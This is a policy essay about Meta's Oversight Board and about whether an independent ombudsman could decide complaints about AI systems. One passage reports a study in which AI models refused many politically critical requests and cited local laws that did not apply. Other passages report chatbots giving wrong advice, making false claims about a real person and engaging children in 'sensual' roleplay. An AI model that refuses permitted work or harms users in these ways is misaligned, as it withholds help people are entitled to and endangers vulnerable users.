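In a little over five years the Board published more than 200 decisions, out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. If "millions" means at least two million, the Board has decided at most about one request in 10,000, whereas Canada's two banking complaint bodies investigated roughly one in nine of the contacts they received in 2018. So a user whose post Meta wrongly removed has practically no chance of a ruling on her own case, and any ruling may take months.

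Paolo Carozza, one of the co-chairs, accepts this. He told Platformer, in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on single posts meant much by themselves. He thinks a case matters when the Board can use it to change something larger, which it does mostly through recommendations.

Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its half-yearly *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* puts the share of recommendations that Meta has implemented "in full or in part" at 75%. If that share applies to the 326, it would be about 245 recommendations.

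The 75% figure is a poor measure of how much Meta has changed, because a small edit counts as much as an overhaul. Suppose the Board makes four recommendations, asking Meta to clarify two definitions, translate a rule into Burmese, and stop using automated tools to remove a whole class of political posts. If Meta refuses only the last, it has implemented 75% of the recommendations but not the most important one.

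Meta also does some of the assessment of whether it has carried out the Board's recommendations. In the appendix to its report, Meta declared one recommendation about publishing data complete because it thought its existing regulatory reports were detailed enough. The Board keeps its own tracker, but it needs Meta's data to check progress, and Platformer has reported that Meta doesn't always supply that data.

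Douek's more basic objection is that the Board tracks whether Meta made a change, not whether the change improved anything for users. Meta's report does include one measure of improvement. After the Board asked for clearer notices to people whose posts Meta removes at a government's request, notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. A few dozen figures like these would be more useful than the 75%.

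### The pilot on disabled accounts

For its first five years the Board didn't review decisions to disable accounts, although losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, and suspensions were the most common complaint to Appeals Centre Europe. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, the Board and Meta had discussed reviewing these decisions for well over a year before agreeing on a pilot.

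The first ruling came on 4 June 2026 and concerned permanent bans for targeting public figures. Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handled bans. The Board called for a fair appeals process and clearer information for users, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

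The ruling may improve Meta's treatment of everyone it bans. But the pilot began with a referral from Meta, and when the Board announced it, it was unclear whether banned users would ever get a regular right of appeal to the Board. A British bank customer can take a complaint to the ombudsman without a referral from her bank.

### The case for the Board and the case against

Defenders can point to changes that outsiders can check. Meta agreed to tell users which rule a removed post had broken. It allowed Iranian protesters to post "death to Khamenei" as political speech. After a Board-led inquiry, it acknowledged that its over-moderation of Palestinian posts in 2021 had harmed people's free expression. Douek credits the Board with reforms that activists had sought for years without success, and with revealing parts of Meta's moderation that had been entirely hidden.

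Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's creation, values it as a place for outsiders to be heard. She told Platformer that before the Board existed, a civil-society group with a complaint had to find someone who knew someone at Facebook, whereas now the group can file a public comment. She reluctantly gave the Board a C when asked to grade it.

Critics complain about the Board's scope and about money. Douek accepts that the Board rules independently, but describes Meta's design as "fairly robust independence mechanisms within an extremely limited jurisdiction". She compares it to courts in authoritarian states, where rulers may let judges decide ordinary disputes freely but keep them away from anything the regime cares about. The Board had no power over advertising or over how Meta's systems choose which posts to promote, and both matter far more to Meta's income than whether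 one post stays up.

Douek also thinks the Board has avoided hard questions within its remit. In 2021 Meta asked the Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board upheld the suspension but left Meta to decide on a permanent ban. More broadly, Douek argues that the Board has never properly explained how free-speech principles developed to restrain governments should apply to a private company.

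Klonick blames the money for some of the Board's caution. "It limits their willingness to push back," she told Platformer, because for many members the job is a very nice paycheck. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. How often the Board overrules Meta can't show whether she is right, because the Board chooses its cases and can choose ones that Meta plainly got wrong.

### What happened when Meta changed its mind

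In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its hate speech rules and stop most proactive moderation. This was the largest change to Meta's content policies since the Board began work, and Meta didn't consult the Board about it. Meta didn't have to, because it chooses when to seek the Board's advice on policy.

The Board at first welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others urged all the members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The members stayed and reviewed the new rules through individual cases. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticised the overhaul and ordered Meta to remove several posts containing racist slurs. It was divided over two posts about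 transgender people but let them stay up. In the reply quoted in The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Meta welcomed the decisions that left up or restored content and didn't mention the others.

So the Board could still rule against Meta on individual posts under the new policy, but it had no part in making the policy. Platformer lists other revelations that the Board did not respond to that year, including that Meta's rules had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and that Meta expected to earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Carozza partly blamed the comparison with a court, which had made members reluctant to comment on anything outside a case.

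The Oversight Board's funding then became uncertain. Meta had given the Board's trust $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and staff expected more layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. According to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”*, Meta would prefer not to end all funding, but it was unclear what the Board would have to change to get more.

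Meta told Engadget that it had committed to funding the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". Engadget's source said that Meta had paid only half of the 2028 funding, which was already less than in earlier years.

On 28 May 2026 the Board announced a top-up to secure its operations through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza added that Meta would keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations. The Board didn't disclose the sum, but heise online's article is titled *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. At $30 million a year, that would last about five months, so the Board either has other money set aside for 2028 or will have to manage on a much smaller budget.

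The cuts followed the Board's criticism, but that doesn't prove they were a punishment. Meta was also shifting moderation from people to automated systems and saving money for AI data centres, and Nick Clegg, the Board's strongest supporter among Meta's executives, had left in 2025. Meta may just have lost interest in the Board.

The Oversight Board still criticised Meta after the top-up. In September 2026 Meta planned to test Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries. It wanted the notes to become its standard way of adding such context, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Board's co-chairs acknowledged that Meta was following their advice to test before expanding, but said it had yet to send them the first report they had asked for, on how it would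 judge the risks in each country. They also urged it to keep fact-checking.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for removing the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election there. They noted that after Brazil's 2022 election the Board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performs, and that Meta still publishes only counts of its own activity, such as accounts removed.

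These statements are decent evidence that the members say what they think even while their funding is in doubt. They also addressed matters beyond pending cases, which Carozza had said the Board used to avoid. But Meta had ignored a central recommendation for years, and the co-chairs could only complain again.

### What the trust protects

An irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already paid but gives Board members no claim on the next payment. Under the bylaws, Meta uses the trust's annual reports to decide how much that payment will be. The table shows which decisions the Board makes and which Meta makes.

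| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does this post stay up? | The Board |
| Which eligible cases does the Board hear? | The Board, from users' appeals and Meta's referrals |
| Who joins the Board? | The members vote, and the managers of the trust's company appoint |
| What kinds of decision can users appeal? | Meta |
| Does a rule change after a ruling? | Meta |
| How much money does the Board get next? | Meta |
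| Can the Board work for another company? | The Board needs Meta's agreement |

The first three rows concern the independence of the Board's decisions, and the Board does well there. The remaining rows concern its existence and scope. An honest ruling can still matter little if Meta has kept the important questions out of the Board's scope or can wait for its funding to run out.

A sector scheme depends less on any one company because it can survive losing a member, as OBSI did when some of Canada's largest banks left. The Oversight Board has only one funder.

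Meta could remove the threat to the Board's existence by endowing it. An endowment of $750 million, less than three times what Meta has already given, would yield $30 million a year indefinitely at a 4% return, although inflation would erode its value. Meta would still control the Board's scope, because it could refuse to let users appeal a new kind of decision or rewrite its policies without asking the Board.

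More funders would help with both problems, and the Board has looked for them. In autumn 2025 it began talks with Meta about working for AI companies, some of which had privately signalled they were open to this. Meta would have to approve changes to the Board's legal documents, and it has so far declined to move forward, according to Engadget's April 2026 article. Meta had readily agreed to amendments when the trust wanted to fund Appeals Centre Europe.

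Meta has a legitimate reason to hesitate, because Board members have received confidential briefings on how its moderation works for years, and the new clients would be its rivals in AI. Any company that set up its own board would probably hesitate too once the board became useful to competitors. But this means the Board needs permission from Meta, its only funder, to stop depending on Meta.

### The Board's work on AI

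The Board already rules on AI-generated posts on Meta's platforms. Its criticism of Meta's policy on manipulated media led the company to adopt new rules for labelling AI content. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. In September 2026 it criticised Meta's deepfake rules, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

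These cases are about what people post. The Board probably can't review a private conversation with one of Meta's own chatbots, because the bylaws exclude messages. So a parent whose child had a "sensual" exchange with a Meta chatbot would be unlikely to get a hearing.

In July 2026 the Board published its first research on something other than social media. Its staff put politically critical requests to ten AI models from six providers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Some requests, for example, were for protest materials aimed at particular governments. Models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict speech and 14% of those about places that protect it, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. The refusals often cited local laws, although the researchers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. Some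 caution may be sensible because a protester in a repressive country runs a real risk, but that reason is weaker when the request comes from abroad.

Meta had no role in the study, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, even though it funds the Board and one of its Llama models was among the ten models studied. The Board recommended that AI companies disclose and explain how they respond to government requests to change what a model will produce.

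The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter of 1 October, addressed AI developers directly, but nothing obliges them to reply. Meta must answer the Board's recommendations in public because it promised to, but OpenAI and Google have made no such promise. No AI company has publicly accepted the Board's oversight.

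## Could such a body decide complaints about AI systems?

AI developers have no ombudsman of their own. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a regulatory review in February that financial "advice" from an AI platform falls outside its remit. Whether a new ombudsman could fill the gap depends on the complaint. The three examples below are invented, and the first is the easiest to decide.

### An account closed without reasons

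A freelance translator pays $20 a month for an AI assistant and keeps two years of glossaries and drafts in it. The company emails her to say it has closed her account for breaking its usage policy, but doesn't name the rule. She appeals and gets the same wording back.

A caseworker would need the conversations that led to the ban, the rule the company relied on, and any notes by the staff or software that flagged her. The company holds all of these. The translator lost her conversations along with her account, and the company may delete them. The body would need the power to order the company to keep these records from the day the complaint arrives.

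*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates two reasons why people can't see how an AI system reached a decision. The model may be too complex to explain, or the company may keep its workings secret. Only secrecy is a serious obstacle to deciding complaints. Perhaps the translator was working on a thriller with a bomb threat in it, and the software flagged her for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. The caseworker can still read the conversation and judge whether it broke the rule.

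The body would judge the ban against the company's own policy on the day it was imposed, and against basic fairness, such as giving a reason. Companies legitimately worry that a fraudster who learns what triggered a ban will avoid it next time. The company could therefore show the details to the caseworker in confidence, while the body tells the translator at least which rule is at issue and roughly what she is supposed to have done.

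An informal process suits this complaint well because the file is short, the sums are small, and the remedy is to reopen the account, return her work or refund her subscription. But the process depends on the company's cooperation. Almost all of Appeals Centre Europe's suspension decisions are defaults, which wouldn't get her glossaries back.

### A loss after wrong advice

A British woman receives a £1,200 tax penalty and asks a general-purpose AI assistant how long she has to appeal. It answers 90 days. The limit is 30, and the tax office refuses her late appeal. She wants the company behind the assistant to pay the £1,200.

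She has a screenshot, which is easy to fake, while the company has the log, which would show her exact question and the answer. If she never mentioned Britain, 90 days may have been correct for some other country. The company also knows which version of the model replied, what hidden instructions it had, and whether it searched the web first.

If a caseworker asks the assistant the same question again and gets a correct answer, that is very weak evidence about what the woman saw, because answers vary between runs and companies replace their models.

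Repeating the question is more useful for judging whether the company was careless. If the original version gets the deadline wrong in 60 attempts out of 100, ordinary testing should have caught the problem. But 100 correct answers wouldn't rule out a fault, because a model that errs 3% of the time would still get every answer right in about one of every 20 such tests (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). These tests need the original version, so companies would have to keep old versions available for as long as people can complain about them. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked its regulator to set clear expectations for record keeping and to make firms explain how AI contributed to an outcome, but those requirements would cover only financial firms.

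Deciding what standard to hold the company to is harder than establishing the facts. If the company had to pay for every wrong answer, it would be insuring its users against errors on any subject they asked about. If it only had to take reasonable care, someone would have to decide what care means for a machine that answers questions about tax, plumbing and divorce, and there is no professional code to borrow from. The body would have to write the standard case by case, and banks already object when the Financial Ombudsman Service does that.

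The problem is smaller when a business's assistant answers questions about the business itself. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, ruled on Jake Moffatt's complaint against Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but another page of its website said otherwise. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the tribunal could decide the case without an explanation of how the chatbot worked.

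In the tax case, it is also unclear whether the wrong answer caused the woman's loss, because her appeal might have failed anyway and the penalty letter itself gave the deadline. If she had a 60% chance of winning, the wrong answer cost her £720 on average. A caseworker who thought her half to blame for not checking the letter might award £360. That figure is rough, but it is better than no award, and going to court over £360 would not be sensible. A capped, informal process suits such a case, provided the body has settled on a standard.

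### Serious harm to a teenager

A 15-year-old boy talks to a companion chatbot for several hours a day for eight months. He stops seeing his friends, the conversations turn to self-harm, and he is now in hospital. His parents complain.

The parents would need their son's whole conversation history, which may run to tens of thousands of messages. They would also need whatever the company knew about his age, any internal warnings about him, its safety test results, and its reasons for designing the chatbot as it did. His doctors, school and family hold the rest of the evidence, including what else was going wrong in his life. He may not want his parents to read the conversations, so someone independent would have to read them first.

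The standard would be whether the company took reasonable steps to protect young users. A caseworker would have to judge the replies together, because each message might look harmless even if the pattern over eight months did not.

Proving cause is the hardest part. Suppose that 4 in 1,000 teenagers with the boy's history end up in hospital each year, and that the figure is 6 in 1,000 among those who also use such a chatbot heavily. Suppose too that the chatbot explains the whole difference. If R is the ratio of the two rates, here 1.5, the chance that the chatbot caused any one case among the heavy users is

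(R − 1) / R = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not the cause, so on these figures alone all six families would lose, even though the chatbot had harmed two of the children. Real figures would be harder to interpret, because unhappy teenagers may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The conversations can change the odds in a particular case, for instance if the chatbot encouraged the boy shortly before he hurt himself.

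An informal body is the wrong place to decide this. The parties would need expert witnesses and a way to question them, and the company would fight to withhold its internal documents. Years of care could cost more than any cap on awards, and a confidential settlement might hide a danger to other children. Under the British model, a family that accepted a final decision would also lose the right to sue, which could be worth far more than the award.

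The body could still help early on. It could order the company to preserve the conversations, get the family a copy if the boy agrees, and alert a regulator, all without affecting their right to sue. The preservation order is probably the most valuable, since some companies delete private chats.

### Developers, deployers and people outside the contract

In these examples, one company both built the model and ran the service, but often these are separate companies. Suppose an insurer's assistant runs on a model rented from an AI developer, and the assistant falsely tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage. The cause could be any of the following.

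| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer loaded last year's policy document | Insurer | Insurer |
| The model misread the correct document | Developer, and the insurer if testing would have revealed it | Both |
| The developer changed the model without telling the insurer | Developer | Mostly the developer |
| The insurer turned off a safeguard | Insurer | Both |

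The customer sees only a chat window, so she can't tell whether the deployer or the developer caused the problem, and she shouldn't have to. The deployer should answer to her and then recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault, as a shop does with a faulty kettle. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An existing ombudsman can already hold an insurer responsible in this way, although the Financial Ombudsman Service says it receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI.

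The rule works less well between the two companies. If the developer's contract caps what it owes, the insurer will pay for mistakes it couldn't have prevented, and the developer will have little reason to fix them. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. They found that assigning responsibility was one of the main difficulties in making AI decisions open to challenge.

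Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then has no logs of how people use their copies and can't correct those copies. If a company offers the model to the public, the body can treat that company as the deployer. But if a man alters a copy on his own computer and uses it to make fake nude pictures of a colleague, no company ran the service, and the body could ask at most whether the developer tested the model properly before release. The man's conduct would be a matter for the police.

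The colleague has never used the system, so she has no account or transcript and may not know which model produced the pictures. An AI ombudsman that served only customers, as most industry schemes do, would turn her away. It could instead accept complaints from anyone the system had harmed. But if the pictures came from a hosted service, the relevant log would belong to another user, and the company might have to search many people's conversations to find it. That intrusion seems justified for fake nude pictures but not for a rude poem about a neighbour.

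### How companies respond when people contest AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made demands of those who built, used or governed an AI system. It identifies six kinds of response by organisations: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, restricting people's ability to challenge them, and delaying and making tactical concessions. OpenAI's defence against the Raines fits this pattern, as does Character.AI's conduct as A.F. describes it.

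Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases from a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the press. These cases are good evidence of what organisations do under pressure, but not of how often they do it, because companies that quietly accepted blame and paid would rarely make the news.

A redress body's procedures could counter several of these responses. A free complaints route makes it harder to shut people out. Secrecy is less useful if the body can demand documents and assume the worst when they aren't provided. Deadlines limit delay. Denials of responsibility are easier to deal with if the deployer always has to answer first.

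Procedure is less effective when a company concedes and then gradually returns to its old behaviour. Pi and colleagues found that success was often partial or reversible, and they advise people to keep up the pressure after an apparent victory. An ombudsman normally closes the case once the customer receives her money. Some failures are also beyond any scheme's reach. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, did not comply with fines under EU data-protection law, and it has no establishment or assets in the EU for regulators to pursue.

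### When a remedy would change the model for everyone

A bank can refund one customer without touching anyone else's account, but an AI company usually serves millions of people from the same model. If the model produces a false claim about a woman's criminal record, the company can't find and delete the claim as it would a database entry. It can retrain the model, but that is expensive and may change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects.

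Companies have cheaper options, such as changing the assistant's hidden instructions, giving it a reliable source to consult, or filtering its output. These fixes can be crude. In 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely said went to prison for bribery. Such a filter protects Hood, but it also blocks answers about anyone else with his name.

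One complaint is a poor basis for a general change to an AI system, such as a stricter filter for conversations about self-harm. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, 10,000 of them dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly interrupts 1% of the rest. It would stop 9,500 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones, roughly 105 for each dangerous one. Some of the interrupted users would be in distress and getting help from the conversation. The filter may still be worth adopting, but a caseworker with one family's file has no evidence from the million users it would wrongly interrupt.

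A body that did not order such a change could still award money or have the company put tighter limits on the teenager's own account. It could also report the problem to a regulator, or publish a recommendation that the company must answer by a set date, as Meta must answer its Oversight Board. Abiri wants an impartial review that can correct both outcomes and rules. A complaints body is well placed to correct the outcome, but someone who can hear from all the affected users should decide on the rule.

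Sometimes a general change is easy because a replacement is ready. In 2020, British students forced the government to withdraw the algorithm that set their A-level grades, and schools' own assessments were available to replace it. Pi and colleagues list available alternatives among the factors that affect whether a challenge succeeds.

### Complaints that AI helps to write

AI also makes it easier to complain about anything. In November 2026 TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported that British public bodies were struggling with a sharp rise in the number and length of complaints, and that many staff blamed chatbots. The original figures support the rise in length better than the rise in number.

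The Financial Ombudsman Service estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. It described submissions citing laws and past decisions that don't exist. Some professional representatives answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages. In some types of case, heavy use of AI also seemed to harden people's positions and lead more of them to ask for an ombudsman's final decision. But the service received 53,600 complaints between April and June 2026, only 600 more than in the previous quarter.

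The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reported 27,625 complaints about English councils in 2025–26, up 33% in a year. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributed the rise to a widening gap between what residents expect and what they get, and didn't mention AI. In Wales, Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, reported that Rhondda Cynon Taf Council had noticed more complaints about social services that were probably written with AI. AI may have contributed to the English rise too, but the ombudsman's figures can't show whether it did.

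The largest surge was in the United States. The CFPB forwards consumers' complaints to financial firms and does not decide them itself. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit reports accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. The bureau blames misuse by, among others, credit-repair firms, which promise to remove bad entries from people's records. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, adds social media influencers. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), a post on the fraud specialist's blog Frank on Fraud, reports that 59.3% of the 2025 complaint texts that the bureau published matched another word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. This suggests copying, a technique older than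 AI. People who had each asked a chatbot for a fresh complaint would seldom produce identical text, though a chatbot may have written some of the templates. The post's count of about 724,000 copies implies only about 1.2 million published texts, so its analysis covers less than a fifth of that year's complaints.

Copied complaints aren't necessarily false. Firms closed 40% of the credit-reporting complaints they received in 2025 with non-monetary relief, such as a correction. That doesn't prove the complaints were sound, because a credit bureau may find it cheaper to delete an entry than to check it. But firms also have their own reasons to call a complaint fraudulent. A single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the roughly 469,800 complaints that firms returned to the CFPB on suspicion of fraud.

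The CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency, and it plans new identity checks. In the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, Diane Thompson accused the CFPB of deliberately creating barriers to reporting illegal conduct.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey of such surges. It collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or credible outsiders had linked a surge in demand on a public service to AI. Requests had become more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some filings to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They expect the greatest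 near-term risk at services that offer money and have relied on difficult paperwork to keep demand down. An AI ombudsman that paid compensation would offer money without the difficult paperwork, and any complainant with a chatbot account could use it to write their complaint.

Longer complaints and more numerous ones cause different problems for a body that charges firms per case. Suppose a case takes ten hours and brings in a fee of £680. If a third of complainants send AI-written replies that each take three extra hours to check, the average rises to 11 hours. The body must then raise its fee to about £750, do less work on each case or let the queue grow. More complaints bring in more fees, so the firms bear the cost. A developer facing 100,000 complaints would owe £68 million in fees whether or not it had done anything wrong, so it would have a strong reason to pay complainants to settle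 even hopeless cases. As people learned of these payments, more of them would bring hopeless cases.

Charging for complaints reduces them. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service first charged professional representatives £250 a case and refunded £175 if the complaint succeeded. In the first year they brought about 78,000 fewer cases, according to the service's *Charging professional representatives*. Almost 27,000 of those were cases that the customer or representative would have abandoned or withdrawn, and they could have cost firms more than £17 million in fees. The share of representatives' cases that succeeded rose from 25% to 37%, although many were still open. The pause on motor finance complaints may explain part of the drop in cases. Representatives said they had dropped lower-value cases, so some customers with good but small complaints probably lost their help.

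Charging ordinary complainants would be worse. Schmitz and colleagues note that fees are quick to introduce but fall hardest on poorer and more vulnerable people. AI-written complaints help some of the same people, such as those who struggle with English or with formal letters. Schmitz and colleagues prefer identity checks and structured forms, which would be unusually easy for an AI ombudsman to use. Users could complain from inside the assistant, which would attach the conversation and the model version automatically. That would stop duplicates and faked screenshots, and the caseworker could read the log instead of 200 pages of argument. People whose accounts the company had closed, and people who never had one, would need another way to complain.

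*AI, Small Voices and Access to Justice*, from FHIO, a British ombudsman scheme for furniture and home improvements, suggests that caseworkers use AI to summarise files and find similar complaints while people make the decisions. An ombudsman for AI complaints would find it awkward to choose a supplier, because the best-known models come from the companies it would judge. It could reduce this problem by running an openly released model on its own computers.

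## How do the proposals for AI redress bodies compare with the evidence?

Academics, research institutes and consumer groups have been proposing bodies to hear complaints about AI systems since at least 2022. Their proposals make a good case that people need such a body, but say very little about who would pay for it. Only one of the ombudsman proposals below names a payer, and only for a trial. This is a serious gap, because how a body is funded and how its decision-makers are chosen affect whether it can judge companies fairly.

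### The AI ombudsman

*AI's Redress Problem* (Ogunleye, 2022), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes ways for people harmed by AI systems to seek a remedy. One is a public AI ombudsman that would act as an "independent arbiter of disputes or complaints", according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*. It would also keep a public record of AI incidents so that regulators could spot trends. A newspaper summary of the proposals, *Artificial intelligence's redress problem* (Ogunleye, 2023), adds that harmed people should be able to sue, alone or in groups, and that AI companies should set up internal ombudsmen as well.

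Ogunleye doesn't say in that summary who would fund the public ombudsman, and her examples make that question harder to answer. Michigan used an automated system to look for fraud in unemployment claims. Accusations rose fivefold, and about 90% of them later proved wrong. In France, an automated benefits system caused delays and errors for 60,000 to 120,000 people. Both were government systems. AI companies could reasonably pay for handling complaints about their own chatbots, but it is less clear why they should pay for handling complaints about a benefits office. An ombudsman that covered both would probably need some public money.

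In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed starting with a pilot of an ombudsman, which it called a "relatively modest investment from Government". This is the only one of these proposals to name a funder, and it does so only for the pilot. The ombudsman would serve people in sectors with no formal way to complain. It would help them resolve their complaints, refer them to a regulator where it could not, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting.

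The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted the ombudsman to have "a mandate to represent the individual", unlike regulators, who must balance different interests. But an ombudsman that represents one side, as an advocate does, cannot also decide the case impartially, and companies would have good reason to object to paying for such a body. The institute may only have meant that the ombudsman should help people explain their complaints, which many ombudsmen already do.

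Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, took up the institute's idea and described two ways to carry it out. Existing ombudsmen could hire people who understand AI, or governments could create specialised ombudsmen to work alongside the existing ones. Pi and Proctor don't say who would pay for either option.

Their example of success is weak evidence for an industry-funded ombudsman. Finnish police had used Clearview AI's facial-recognition software, without proper privacy safeguards, to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse. In 2021 Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be told and that Clearview erase their data. Despite its name, that office is a public regulator with legal powers, and no company paid for its investigation. It acted after the police reported the breach themselves, so no victim had to complain.

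Pi and Proctor make a more useful suggestion about an earlier stage, which is that the law should require companies to tell people they can contest an AI decision. Many people don't know that an AI system was involved. In Pittsburgh, the public found out about a predictive policing algorithm 20 months after the city started using it. Telling people could matter a lot, judging by Canadian banking, where most unresolved complaints never got past the branch or the call centre.

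A similar Canadian proposal, by Badri Narayanan, combines an AI Ombudsperson Office with clearer liability laws and a national platform for reporting incidents.

### Australia's digital ombudsman

Australia has got further than anyone else, although it still has no ombudsman for AI complaints. Its competition regulator, the ACCC, recommended an ombudsman for digital platforms. According to *Consumer law reform*, a summary by the law firm Allens, the ombudsman should be able to compel information, order compensation, make binding decisions, and investigate and refer systemic issues. Platforms that refused to take part or ignored a decision would face penalties.

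In its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* (2023), the consumer group CHOICE asked the government to have this ombudsman handle complaints about AI systems too. It argued that someone harmed online may not know whether the problem concerns privacy, human rights or consumer law, so one body should take the complaint and pass it on if necessary. CHOICE did not discuss funding in this submission, and referred readers to an earlier one for details of the model.

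The Australian government has put parts of the idea into practice. AdviserVoice's *AFCA authorised as External Dispute Resolution service for Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) reports that banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms had to join AFCA, the country's financial ombudsman, by 1 September 2026, and that AFCA will hear complaints about scams from 31 March 2027. The draft rules covered social media, search engines and instant messaging, according to the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025). Australians who lose money to a fake investment advertised on social media will therefore have an ombudsman, but those who lose money by following a chatbot's wrong advice will not have one if no scam was involved.

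There is some demand for a broader scheme. Australia's telecoms ombudsman receives more than 50 complaints a month about digital platforms, according to Information Age's *Scammed?*. But in May 2026, nearly three years after CHOICE's submission, Australia's digital regulators were still gathering evidence about which disputes had no outside body to handle them, according to MLex's *Australia's digital-platform forum to focus on dispute-resolution mechanisms* (2026).

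Parliament then passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that it covers AI chatbot providers. Users will be able to sue over harm from AI and other online services, and companies face fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of their global revenue. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, promised "external dispute resolution pathways". It is unclear whether these will include an ombudsman. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the Greens, who made the deal that got the bill through, have wanted one for years.

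### Boards and courts that companies set up

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have proposed something similar for AI companies. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) want independent bodies with funding that the company can't take back, and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. The company would have to obey some of the body's decisions and reply publicly to the rest. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel responds to Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Nossel wants users to get explanations for decisions that affect them, ways to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals, and independent oversight.

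Nossel doesn't say who would pay for the oversight. Yoshino and Lemos imply that the company would, but don't say how much or who would decide the next payment. Meta's board has found that irrevocable funding doesn't guarantee another payment. Yoshino and Lemos's proposal could still help users, because a body that publishes its reasons can change how a company treats everyone. But the body would judge whether a company had kept to its stated values, and none of the three proposes compensation for people such as the woman with the £1,200 tax penalty. All three also have an interest in the idea, since their board has been looking for work with AI companies.

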